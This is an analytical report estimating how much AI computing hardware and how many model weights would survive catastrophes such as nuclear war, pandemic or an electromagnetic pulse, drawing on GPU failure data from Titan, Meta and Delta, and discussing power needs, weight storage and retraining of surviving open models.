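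In another way, the Amazon case makes hardware survival look harder than it would be. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. A company that can order new servers has little reason to dry out, clean and test damaged ones. Survivors who knew that no more chips were coming would try much harder, and could probably rescue some of the accelerators from a site that Amazon would write off.

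Haranas reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Any estimate of survival based only on data centres' distance from cities and bases would miss such attacks.

### Why a pandemic spares the machines

If the operators of a data centre all fell ill on the same day, most of its servers would keep running until something broke. Modern servers switch themselves off when they get too hot, so even a cooling failure would usually leave the chips intact. Some would still be lost to fires that nobody put out, water leaks and theft. Physically losing more than a few per cent seems unlikely unless public order broke down.

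Shortages of technicians, spare parts and fuel would later raise the attrition rate, so including them in the survival fraction too would count the same damage twice.

A pandemic would not damage the fabs' machines either. It could therefore keep chipmaking shut for years only if it killed or scattered a large share of the people who run the fabs and their suppliers, or if society could no longer support them. A pandemic that severe would very likely also kill or scatter many of the people who run data centres.

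### Illustrative survival fractions

The table below turns these considerations into numbers for use in later calculations. All the loss rates are assumptions, chosen to show a plausible range. Since about 82 per cent of the world's capacity is in the United States and China and 18 per cent is elsewhere, the survival fraction is

s = 0.82 × (1 − d) + 0.18 × (1 − e)

where d is the share of hardware lost in those two countries and e the share lost in the rest of the world. For example, if the two countries lost half their hardware and everyone else kept theirs, s would be 0.41 + 0.18, or 0.59. The row for a pulse uses the American share alone, 72 per cent. The rows for nuclear war include any damage from pulses.

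The last column multiplies each fraction by the roughly 40 million H100e in operation at the end of 2026. Because the stock has grown so fast, losing nine tenths of it would only return the world to the capacity it had about two and a half years earlier.

| Scenario | Assumed physical loss | Survival fraction | Capacity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| War over Taiwan that closes the main fabs and spares data centres elsewhere | 0 to 2 per cent worldwide | 0.98 to 1 | 39 to 40 million H100e |
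| Severe pandemic | 0 to 5 per cent worldwide | 0.95 to 1 | 38 to 40 million H100e |
| Electromagnetic pulse over the United States, with no other attack | 5 to 50 per cent of American hardware | 0.64 to 0.96 | 26 to 39 million H100e |
| Limited nuclear war between the United States and China | 10 to 30 per cent in the two countries, none elsewhere | 0.75 to 0.92 | 30 to 37 million H100e |
| Large nuclear war between the United States and China | 50 to 90 per cent in the two countries, none elsewhere | 0.26 to 0.59 | 10 to 24 million H100e |
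| Large nuclear war that spreads to many other countries | 90 to 100 per cent in the two countries, 50 per cent elsewhere | 0.09 to 0.17 | 4 to 7 million H100e |

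## How long could surviving chips be kept running?

Owners often retire accelerators that still work because newer chips would earn more from the same electricity and floor space. Estimates of how long accelerators last often combine these retirements with physical failures, which makes them a poor guide to how quickly chips would fail after a catastrophe.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee shut down Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs, in August 2019 after seven years and replaced it with a faster machine, according to Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020). Goedecke argues in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that Titan could have kept running, but that the money and maintenance effort were better spent on newer hardware.

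AI companies face the same choice. In Goedecke's rough comparison, a Blackwell chip does five times the work of Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, for twice the electricity. A data centre with a fixed power supply could do 2.5 times as much work by replacing its A100s with Blackwells. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that once this gap is wide enough, powering and cooling an old chip costs more than its work earns, so the chip is worth almost nothing even if it works perfectly. Growth in computing power also makes old chips look shorter-lived than they are. Epoch AI finds that older generations tend to make up less than half of Nvidia's total computing power about four years after their launch, which would happen even if none of them had broken.

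If the fabs closed, there would be no new chips to replace an A100, so it would be worth running for as long as it worked and had power. Where electricity was short, survivors would run the newest chips first because they are more efficient, and keep the older ones in reserve.

### Three years or six?

The industry argues about chip lifetimes mainly because of accounting. A company spreads a chip's cost over the years it expects to use it, so the yearly cost is half as high, and reported profit is higher, if it assumes six years instead of three. The investor Michael Burry and Mihir Kshirsagar, who wrote the Princeton article, think two or three years is realistic, while Nvidia defends four to six, according to SpaceDaily. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports an analyst's view that old chips remain well used and lose value fairly slowly.

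Most of this evidence is about prices. Kshirsagar points out that the cost of renting an H100 fell from over $8 an hour to about $2 by December 2025. That drop is weak evidence of how many H100s had broken, and rents rose again in early 2026.

Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* popularised the claim that a heavily used GPU physically lasts one to three years. Goedecke traced it to a social media post by an anonymous investor, who quoted an unnamed AI architect at Google as saying "the lifespan will be three years at most". The architect gave no failure data, and the quotation probably came from a service that pays insiders to answer investors' questions, which rewards people for sounding certain.

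Goedecke also collected reports of chips lasting longer. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full load, and the head of Amazon Web Services said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. An anonymous commenter reported that a university cluster had lost less than 20 per cent of its GPUs in six years. The statements from Google and Amazon show that some accelerators last six to eight years, but not what share of them do. Google's old TPUs may be what is left of a much larger group, and Amazon could have replaced many failed parts without retiring a server.

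### What went wrong inside Titan

The best long record of GPU failures comes from the Titan supercomputer. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, a 2020 reliability study, covers more than 100,000 years of combined GPU service.

Titan needed repairs before it entered regular service. Oak Ridge Today reported that its roughly 20,000 connectors, each with about 100 pins, contained too much gold, which weakened the solder and made it crack. Workers had to re-solder hundreds of connectors a week. After the repairs, the machine was "much more stable than we anticipated", according to a team member quoted in The Next Platform's *Lessons Learned on the World's Largest GPU Supercomputer*. About one GPU failed each week, or about 0.3 per cent of Titan's GPUs a year, whereas engineers had projected one failure a day.

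Titan's failures began to rise in July 2015, and at the worst point it was losing 12 nodes a day. Each node had one GPU, so if every loss had been a dead GPU, this would have been 23 per cent of them a year. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues attribute the problem to a manufacturing fault on the card that carries the chip, not in the chip itself (*GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*). Wang, Oral and colleagues trace the fault to a type of resistor that does not resist sulphur (*Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*). Silver sulphide formed on the resistor and eventually broke the circuit. The failure was permanent, and it could happen to an idle GPU as long as current reached the resistor.

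Heat sped up the failures. Titan's cooling air entered at the bottom of each cabinet and warmed as it rose past three cages of GPUs. *SSH-Net*, a 2026 reanalysis of the data, finds lower survival in the top cage than in the bottom one for both main types of failure. Goedecke reads the original survival curves as showing that over 95 per cent of the GPUs in the bottom cage lasted three years. After six years, survival was over 90 per cent in the best positions in that cage and over 60 per cent in the worst. That is an average loss of less than 2 per cent a year in the best positions and less than 9 per cent in the worst.

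Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analysed the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge had installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 failed with memory errors and 1,127 by losing their connection to the rest of the computer, many at an age of about three and a half years. The other 15,099 had not failed when their records ended. The 4,220 failures are equivalent to roughly 4 or 5 per cent a year. But Oak Ridge had by then removed thousands of the GPUs most likely to fail, so a fleet without replacements would have had a higher failure rate. Few of the GPUs installed from 2016 onwards failed, but their records covered at most about three and a half years.

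Most of the world's accelerators are less than two years old and belong to a handful of designs. If one of those designs has a hidden defect like Titan's, its chips could run almost perfectly at first, and then a large share of them could fail within a year or two. Nobody could know in advance whether today's cards have such a defect.

### Crashed jobs and dead chips

Studies of newer GPUs mostly count errors and interrupted work, which are far more common than permanent failures. The often-quoted figure of 9 per cent a year comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, of which 148 came from GPUs or the links between them and 72 from the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. According to a calculation relayed by TrendForce, those 220 interruptions equal 1.3 per cent of the number of GPUs in 54 days, or about 9 per cent in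 a year. This figure, which SpaceDaily calls an annual failure rate, probably overstates how many H100s fail permanently, because a GPU that interrupts a job may work again after a restart, and the same GPU can interrupt several jobs.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta, a research machine at the University of Illinois with 1,168 A40, A100 and H100 GPUs. The study combined 855 days of system logs with records of users' jobs, and merged repeated messages so that each fault was counted once. Errors in the links between GPUs occurred every 6.9 hours on average, but they did not each destroy a GPU, or Delta would have run out within a year. About a third did not even stop the job, because the hardware detected the damaged data and sent it again.

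Other errors on Delta took more work to fix but usually didn't require a new chip. The least reliable component was a small control processor on the GPU, and when it failed, staff had to restart the whole node. One such incident took 23 hours, including the wait for other jobs on the node to finish. When a row of GPU memory goes bad, the GPU can switch to a spare row, and it needs replacing only if these repairs keep failing. Nodes were available 99.5 per cent of the time, but Cui and colleagues estimate that a large system would need 5 to 20 per cent more GPUs than its work requires, so that jobs could continue while some nodes were out of service.

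*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers a much larger sample of 4 million jobs, run over 11 months on two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s. The jobs used 150 million GPU-hours, or about 17,000 GPU-years. The source of a failure was often hard to identify. When GPUs working together stop exchanging data, the one that reports the problem may be healthy and waiting for another. Meta's software checks every node every few minutes and removes faulty ones from use until they pass all the tests. Without these checks, the scheduler would keep assigning work to the same bad nodes, and large jobs would keep crashing even though nearly all the chips were sound.

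### How fast would the stock shrink?

If accelerators fail at a constant rate λ and nobody replaces them, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N₀ × s × e^(−λt)

where N₀ and s mean the same as before and e is about 2.718. This is the earlier formula with losses spread evenly through the year, so that a, the share lost in a year, equals 1 − e^(−λ). At λ = 0.30, for example, 26 per cent of the chips fail in the first year. The half-life, the time until half are gone, is 0.69 divided by λ.

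| Failure rate λ | Half-life | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent a year | About 14 years | 78 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 10 per cent a year | About 7 years | 61 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 30 per cent a year | About 2.3 years | 22 per cent | 5 per cent |

The lowest rate is close to Titan's average, and the middle one is slightly above the rate derived from Meta's interruptions. The highest is above Titan's peak and would fit a neglected fleet or one with a serious shared defect. Epoch AI assumes in its sales data that chips typically last three to six years. If chips physically failed after that long on average, 17 to 33 per cent would fail each year. The measured rates are mostly well below this, so the assumption probably reflects the retirement of working chips as well as failures.

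An annual failure rate of 5 to 10 per cent seems the best guess for chips with good cooling and competent staff. If a large nuclear war left 10 million H100e, the low end of the range for a war confined to the United States and China, 6 to 8 million would still work after five years. Even at 30 per cent a year, 2.2 million would remain, more than OpenAI could use at the end of 2025, although they would be scattered over many sites.

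Real failure rates change with age. New electronics often have some early failures, then a period with few failures, then more as parts wear out. Survivors with a young fleet could therefore lose chips more slowly than the table shows for the first few years and faster later.

### What would slow the losses, or speed them up

Given the Titan data, better cooling is the obvious first step in extending the chips' lives. Operators could leave the hottest positions in each rack empty, move work to cold climates, or cap the power that each chip draws. A modest cap usually reduces speed by a smaller percentage than it reduces power, so operators could also do more computing with scarce electricity.

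Technicians could keep more chips in service by stripping dead machines for parts. Each of Meta's A100 servers holds eight GPUs. If 100 of these servers each lost one GPU, the 700 good ones would fill 87 servers, with four left over. The other 13 servers would supply fans, power units and cables. Blackwell chips are harder to regroup because they mostly come in units that combine two GPUs with an ordinary processor. A single failure might put a good GPU out of use too, unless someone could repair the board.

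Storage could help even more. If survivors have power for only some of their chips, they can keep the rest switched off and bring them out as the running ones fail. Suppose the reserve is k times as large as the running cluster, fits the same servers and does not deteriorate. The cluster can then stay at full strength for

k / λ years

Survivors who could power a quarter of their chips would have three spares for every chip in use. The spares would last 30 years if 10 per cent of the running chips failed each year, and 10 years if 30 per cent did. These figures are upper limits, because stored chips also deteriorate somewhat, especially in damp or polluted air. Even so, chip failures would probably matter little as long as electricity was much scarcer than chips.

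Several conditions after a catastrophe would raise the failure rate. Smoke from fires and exhaust from generators can carry sulphur, which ruined Titan's resistors. Dust blocks fans and filters. An unsteady power supply stresses components, and repeated heating and cooling can crack solder. Liquid-cooled servers also need pumps, seals and clean coolant, and a leak can destroy several accelerators at once.

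### Electricity and cooling

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) reproduces an industry projection that assumes 1,500 watts for each GPU in a cluster. At that rate, 1,000 accelerators need 1.5 megawatts, or about 13 million kilowatt-hours a year, and 100,000 need 150 megawatts, or about 1.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Blackwell chips draw more, and 100,000 of them would need about 275 megawatts at the 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent of OpenAI's data centres in 2025.

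A diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours from a litre of fuel, so running 1,000 accelerators would take about 9,000 litres a day. A government or a large company could supply that, though it would be expensive. A small hydroelectric plant could power the same chips without fuel. Running 100,000 accelerators would take 900,000 litres a day, or 25 to 30 road tankers, so in practice a cluster of that size needs a power station and working transmission lines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey of more than 500 machines, compares the power used by systems with more than 100,000 chips to that of a medium-sized city.

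Running the whole surviving stock would take far more power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that 15 million H100e require over 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City. That is at least 0.7 kilowatts per H100e. The 10 million H100e in the war example would need 7 gigawatts at that rate and 11 gigawatts at OpenAI's. Hospitals, water pumps and food storage would need whatever power there was more urgently.

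Nearly all the electricity the chips use ends up as heat. A thousand accelerators give off as much as a thousand small electric heaters running in one building. Large fans and cold outdoor air could be enough for a small air-cooled cluster. Dense liquid-cooled racks need their own pumps and pipes, which are hard to replace with improvised parts.

### Networks, staff and software

Network hardware would probably outlast the accelerators. Borrill's paper assumes that an optical transceiver, which turns electrical signals into light, runs for an average of 10 million hours before it fails permanently. At that rate, less than 0.1 per cent would fail each year, and a cluster of 20,000 GPUs with 100,000 transceivers would lose one about every four days. A link would also drop out briefly about every three hours, which would interrupt work but use up no spare parts. Alibaba measured a higher failure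 rate, with 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and their nearest switches failing each month, or about 0.7 per cent a year. Even that is much lower than the likely failure rate of accelerators, and clusters no longer in use would supply spares. The large switches at the centre of a network are a greater worry, since there are few of them and each connects many servers.

The work for technicians grows with the size of the cluster. At a failure rate of 10 per cent a year, a cluster of 1,000 accelerators would lose about two chips a week, which a small team could handle. A cluster of 100,000 would lose about 27 a day, and temporary faults would be far more common than dead chips. Technicians would have to find each fault, decide whether a restart would fix it, and replace the part if not. Automatic checks would help with this only as long as someone understood and maintained them.

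Survivors would also need copies of the right software. Accelerators depend on drivers, which let the operating system use the chip, and on firmware, which runs on the hardware. Borrill notes that GPUs with different firmware versions can fail when they work together, and that a mismatch between the driver and Nvidia's link-management program can disable the links between GPUs. A cluster assembled from several sites would be prone to both problems. An archive of installation files would solve most of these mismatches, but someone would have to make it before the internet failed.

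Manufacturers sign their firmware with a secret cryptographic key, and the chip rejects any version without a valid signature. Old signed versions would keep working, but nobody without the key could fix a fault in them. Licence checks are a smaller problem for most Nvidia hardware, because the ordinary driver works without a licence server, though some products for sharing a GPU among several users need one. Cloud hardware would probably be harder to restart. Google's TPUs and Amazon's own chips work inside company-wide systems that handle logins, encryption keys and the assignment of machines, so staff at a site cut off from headquarters might be unable to use healthy chips. This is an inference from how such companies generally run their data centres, and there seems to be no published test of an isolated site.

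After a nuclear war or an electromagnetic pulse, electricity would probably be the first bottleneck, especially for large clusters. Chips, cables and switches fail one at a time, but a power failure stops every chip at once. Delta's record also suggests that the biggest interruptions start outside the GPUs. None of its eight system-wide outages in 855 days came from a GPU. Network faults caused three, file-system errors two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply one. After a pandemic, the first shortage would probably be of staff. In a war over Taiwan that left other countries unharmed, power and staff might both remain available, and attrition would then set the limit.

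### A fleet without a supplier

Iran kept some of its American F-14 fighters flying for decades after the United States cut off the supply of parts in 1979, partly by stripping other F-14s and partly by making components itself. Operators of surviving accelerators could strip other machines for parts in the same way, but they could make only the simplest parts themselves. A good workshop can make a bracket, a pipe or perhaps a fan, but not a GPU or its memory.

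Titan is a closer comparison because by the time its GPUs were failing in large numbers, Nvidia had stopped making them. Zimmer and colleagues describe how Oak Ridge decided which GPUs to replace first, using a model Nvidia built to predict failures from a GPU's age, position and exposure to heat. At the peak, the model predicted over 90 per cent of failures. Oak Ridge's engineers also considered moving the old GPUs around, but putting them in hotter positions would have made them fail sooner.

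A job that runs on thousands of GPUs usually stops when any one of them fails. Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job on 4,000 GPUs could expect to run for 57 hours between failures if all the GPUs were new, 18.5 hours if half were old, and 11 hours if all were old. Oak Ridge therefore began giving the newer GPUs to the largest jobs and sending small jobs, and those that needed no GPU, to the older ones. In simulations, this gave large jobs a third more time on reliable GPUs. Wang and colleagues report that some users adapted by splitting their work into smaller jobs, while others reserved one or two spare nodes and had the software restart automatically after a failure.

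Survivors could do all of this without new chips, but they could not repeat Oak Ridge's replacement programme. Oak Ridge obtained 9,500 GPUs, about half of Titan's total, because suppliers could still find or build more of a discontinued model. Without those replacements, every large job on Titan would have had to run on the old GPUs, with a failure about every 11 hours at 4,000 nodes.

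## Which AI models would survive, and what would they be worth?

Because people can copy model weights exactly, a single surviving file would preserve everything that months of training had produced.

The best open-weight model at the end of 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot launched it in October and put the weights on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models, in early November. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, but uses only about 104 billion at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

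A design called a mixture of experts makes this possible. Kimi K3, the July 2026 model from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro, contains 896 small networks called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a routing step picks 16 of them. The choice changes with each token, so all 896 have to stay in memory. K3.1 Pro therefore needs about as much arithmetic as a model with 104 billion parameters, but as much memory as one with 2.8 trillion.

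### Running the largest open model

The size of a model's weights in gigabytes (GB) is

billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

K3.1 Pro's weights take up 5.6 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits reduces this to 1.4 TB. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) gives the same sizes. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone need at least 70 chips at 16 bits, or 18 at 4 bits.

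| Model | Bits per parameter | Size of weights | Minimum hardware for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 16 | 5,600 GB | 70 H100s |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 | 1,400 GB | 18 H100s |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.5 | 875 GB | 11 H100s |
| Qwen 3.5, 35 billion parameters | 4 | 17.5 GB | One gaming card with 24 GB |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 4 | 13 GB | One gaming card with 16 GB |

Survivors would probably lose nothing by using the 4-bit version. According to NVIDIA, Moonshot prepared K3 for 4-bit weights late in its training and released it in that form. K3.1 Pro probably uses the same format, since its download page has the same labels.

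In practice the model needs more than 18 chips. K3's file is 1.56 TB because some parts use more than 4 bits and each block of numbers needs a shared scaling factor. Holding the file in memory takes 20 H100s, and the model needs additional memory for the text it is processing.

The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s in four servers (*Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference*, 2026). Its software splits every layer of the model evenly among the chips, so the number of chips has to divide both 96 and 7,168, two dimensions of K3's layers. The largest number that does is 32, and the next largest, 16, would provide too little memory. Each chip had about 10 GB of memory free once the model was running, and the system was ready 11 minutes after launch.

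Hyperstack's four servers were connected by ordinary Ethernet, without the specialised network that large training clusters use, so survivors could build such a system from a few salvaged servers. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, 32 H100s would draw 48 kilowatts, and a diesel generator would burn about 290 litres a day to power them.

Newer accelerators have more memory, so Kimi K3 needs fewer of them. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X. Nvidia's B200 has less memory, so K3 needs at least 16 of them. TechNode reports that K3.1 Pro also runs on Huawei's systems, which matters for Chinese sites like Horinger. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for serving many people, according to Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026).

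Survivors with fewer chips could round the weights further. According to the instructions for *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a compressed version of K3, conversion takes 35 to 40 minutes on eight H200s, and the result runs on eight GPUs. Rounding this coarse usually makes a model somewhat less accurate.

Even in the worst case in the earlier table of survival fractions, the 4 million H100e left would be enough to run roughly 100,000 copies of K3.1 Pro at 32 H100s each. This comparison is rough because H100e doesn't account for memory, but the surviving chips would be far more than enough to restart AI in the easiest sense, provided that a few dozen of them were in the same place and had power.

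### Models for one computer

Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, needs about 14 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter and generates 85 tokens a second on consumer hardware, according to GMI Cloud's *Which GPU Clouds Support Kimi K2 and the Latest Open Source LLMs*. That is faster than most people read. A laptop with enough memory can also run it, though usually more slowly.

Such models are more capable than their size suggests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model released in February 2026, scored 144.9. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's flagship of August 2025, scored 144.7. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the two are about level.

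In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer GPU matched frontier models within a year, a result listed in *Open-weight models*. If that still holds, a consumer GPU at the end of 2026 can run a model about as good as the best of late 2025. Such a model could write and correct programs, translate, summarise documents and explain technical subjects. An experienced programmer could give it routine work but would have to check the results. Small models tend to store fewer obscure facts than large ones, so they would be more useful alongside a surviving library.

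Some useful models are even smaller. Farmers in East Africa use one that runs on a phone without a signal to diagnose cassava diseases from photos of leaves, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). After a catastrophe, models like this would keep working wherever people could charge a phone.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding when a closed model first reached the score that the best open-weight model has now. Epoch AI did this for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average gap of four months, compared with three months in its previous analysis. It counted an open model as having caught up if the closed model's lead was small enough to be due to chance. If the open model had to outscore the closed one, the average gap would be six months.

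*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and measured the gap on particular days. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model scored the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

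Open models trail closed ones by more on benchmarks whose questions are kept private. In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. This is most likely because developers train on tasks resembling the public tests, and perhaps sometimes on the questions themselves. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that Chinese developers of open models focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American developers of closed ones, and that closed models are generally more useful than open models with similar scores.

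The private results may exaggerate the gap a little. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a mistake in a host's setup can lower the models' scores.

The gap also depends on the task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer work, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4. On ProgramBench, which involves rebuilding an entire program, K3.1 Pro scored 31.5 and Opus 5.5 scored 65.0. On a version of Terminal-Bench for scientific work, K3.1 Pro scored 38.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1. Epoch AI found open models 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity in October 2026. Moonshot deliberately removed cybersecurity material from K3.1 Pro's training, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), so survivors would have a model that is weaker in that area.

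Extrapolating from a single index can be misleading. In June, Dborin (2026) extended the trend in one popular index and found that the gap between open-source and frontier models would reach zero on 3 December 2026 (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*). Dborin doubted the result because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

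Cloutier, Kan and colleagues are more optimistic about open models in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026). They divide recent AI history into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and find that the time open models take to match an era's first leading closed model has roughly halved with each new era. In the latest era, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. K3 also scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still preferred Fable for their own daily work.

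Results from real use are also a reason for caution. 问舟 reports that K3.1 Pro placed first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how users' actual tasks turn out.

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide for survivors, because much of their work would be unlike anything in a public test. By that measure, someone with only open weights would start 8 to 10 months behind the best released closed models, and further behind any stronger unreleased ones. Those months reflect the pace of progress before the catastrophe, when new chips kept arriving, so catching up with a shrinking stock of chips could take much longer.

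### Why closed weights could be lost

A closed model could survive physically and still be unusable. Developers and cloud companies say little about how they store their most valuable weights, so what follows is an inference from common security practice.

Each data centre that runs a closed model needs a copy of its weights, so a popular model that serves customers from several regions may exist at dozens of sites, but an unreleased one may be at only one or two. Companies normally encrypt the stored file, and a separate system gives the key to authorised machines. If that system were destroyed or out of reach, technicians could recover an intact drive but still be unable to read it. Nobody could find a modern 256-bit key by trying every possibility, even with all the surviving accelerators.

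A running model has its weights ready for use in the accelerators' memory, but that memory loses its contents when the power fails. Staff might have only minutes of battery power to copy the weights to a drive, and the safeguards against theft would hinder them. They would also need the developer's private program for running the model.

A developer could prepare by keeping encrypted copies of its model weights on several continents and dividing the key among five trusted people so that any three could reconstruct it. It is not publicly known whether any developer has done this. Without such a plan, recovering the best closed models would depend on a small group of people and at least one working site.

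### How many copies of open weights exist?

Nobody seems to have counted the full copies of the largest open models, and download figures are a poor substitute. In a test, Hyperstack downloaded four complete copies of K3 in about 32 minutes, one for each server. The servers were temporary rentals that the cloud company could take back at any time, so the downloads may have left no lasting copy. But a university could download a model once and copy it to several clusters.

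Two copies of a model on Hugging Face may be stored in the same location. *Kimi K3*, another user's upload of K3's files, is on the same hosting service as Moonshot's original, so one failure could make both unavailable.

K3 is easy to keep at home, since its 1.56 TB fits on one 2 TB drive and takes about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. But few people have much reason to keep a copy, because they could not run the model. Most full copies are therefore probably in data centres, with perhaps dozens or a few hundred elsewhere, though this is a guess. Small models are much more likely to survive, because people keep them on the laptops and gaming computers that run them.

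If there are n copies, and each has an independent probability q of surviving, the probability that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If 50 copies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be over 99 per cent. If the 50 copies were in only five places, and the copies in each place survived or perished together, it would be 41 per cent. A few copies in distant countries would improve the odds more than many in the same group of data centres. One surviving drive would be enough to restore the model everywhere, since someone could carry it to a site with working accelerators even if the internet had failed.

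Any archive of software for the surviving chips should also include a program that can run the model. One such program, vLLM, could run K3 at release only from ready-made packages, because vLLM relied on several unfinished components. Anyone storing K3's weights should therefore store one of these packages with them.

### How long would a stored copy last?

Flash drives, including the solid-state drives in laptops and servers, store data as electric charges, which leak away when a drive has no power. The industry standard requires drives at the end of their rated life to keep data without power for one year at 30°C if they are consumer drives, and for three months at 40°C if they are server drives. Lightly used drives in a cool room usually keep their data for years, but weights on worn drives in a hot, abandoned data centre could start to decay within months.

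Hard disks store data magnetically, which lasts much longer. Their moving parts can seize after years on a shelf, but many disks would probably still work after a decade. Magnetic tape is better for long storage, and manufacturers commonly rate it for about 30 years in cool, dry conditions. One recent 18 TB cartridge could hold 11 copies of K3, but reading it would require a compatible tape drive, which few people own.

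Survivors with a computer and spare drives could avoid most of this risk by making a fresh copy every year or two. At 200 megabytes a second, copying K3 takes a little over two hours. To detect damage, they could compare each file's checksum, a short number that changes if any part of the file does, with one recorded earlier. K3's weights come in 96 separate files, so survivors could assemble one good copy from two damaged ones if the damage was in different files.

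### Improving a surviving model

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by continuing to train K3, and launched it less than three months after publishing K3's weights. According to its announcement on Kimi, the company's product site, Moonshot used much more computation than before for post-training, the stage after pre-training, and had the model practise tasks in hundreds of fields. It also changed part of the model's design and the data from an intermediate training stage. K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, so Moonshot narrowed the gap without repeating the pre-training. It has not published the cost.

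Older models give a better idea of how much computation later training takes. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, which builds on V3, took 4.0 × 10²⁴ in total. The later training therefore added only about a fifth to the computation, but the score on Epoch AI's index rose by 9 points, from 133 to 142. The average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points. Some of R1's advantage comes from writing out long chains of reasoning, so each answer also takes more computation.

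An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If training used 40 per cent of that speed, 1,000 H100s could do the extra 0.7 × 10²⁴ operations in about 20 days. Practice on problems often uses chips less efficiently, so a month or two is more realistic. Further training takes much less computation than training from scratch because the model already has general knowledge of language, programming and science, and needs far fewer examples to learn something new.

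Larger models still need more memory to train. Standard methods for adjusting every parameter store about 16 bytes of data for each one, including a record of recent changes. K3.1 Pro would need 45 TB, the combined memory of 560 H100s.

Low-rank adaptation needs much less memory than training all the weights, because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each large table of numbers. A 7,168 by 7,168 table has about 51 million entries. The addition can be the product of two thin tables, one with 16 columns and the other with 16 rows, which together have only about 229,000 entries, or 0.4 per cent as many. A group that could barely run K3.1 Pro might therefore be able to adapt it to a specialised task with a modestly larger cluster. The method works well for adapting a model but is less likely to produce a large rise in general ability.

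Through distillation, survivors could train a small model on worked examples written by the large one, bringing its skills to places with only one gaming card. In vLLM's test, K3 generated 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 recent Nvidia chips. At that speed, it could write 1,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each in about 12 hours.

Developers of open models also train them on the outputs of closed models, a practice called distillation. They would lose that source of training data if the closed models' services shut down. According to Interconnects, distillation helps Chinese developers but is not decisive, so the loss would probably slow them but not stop them.

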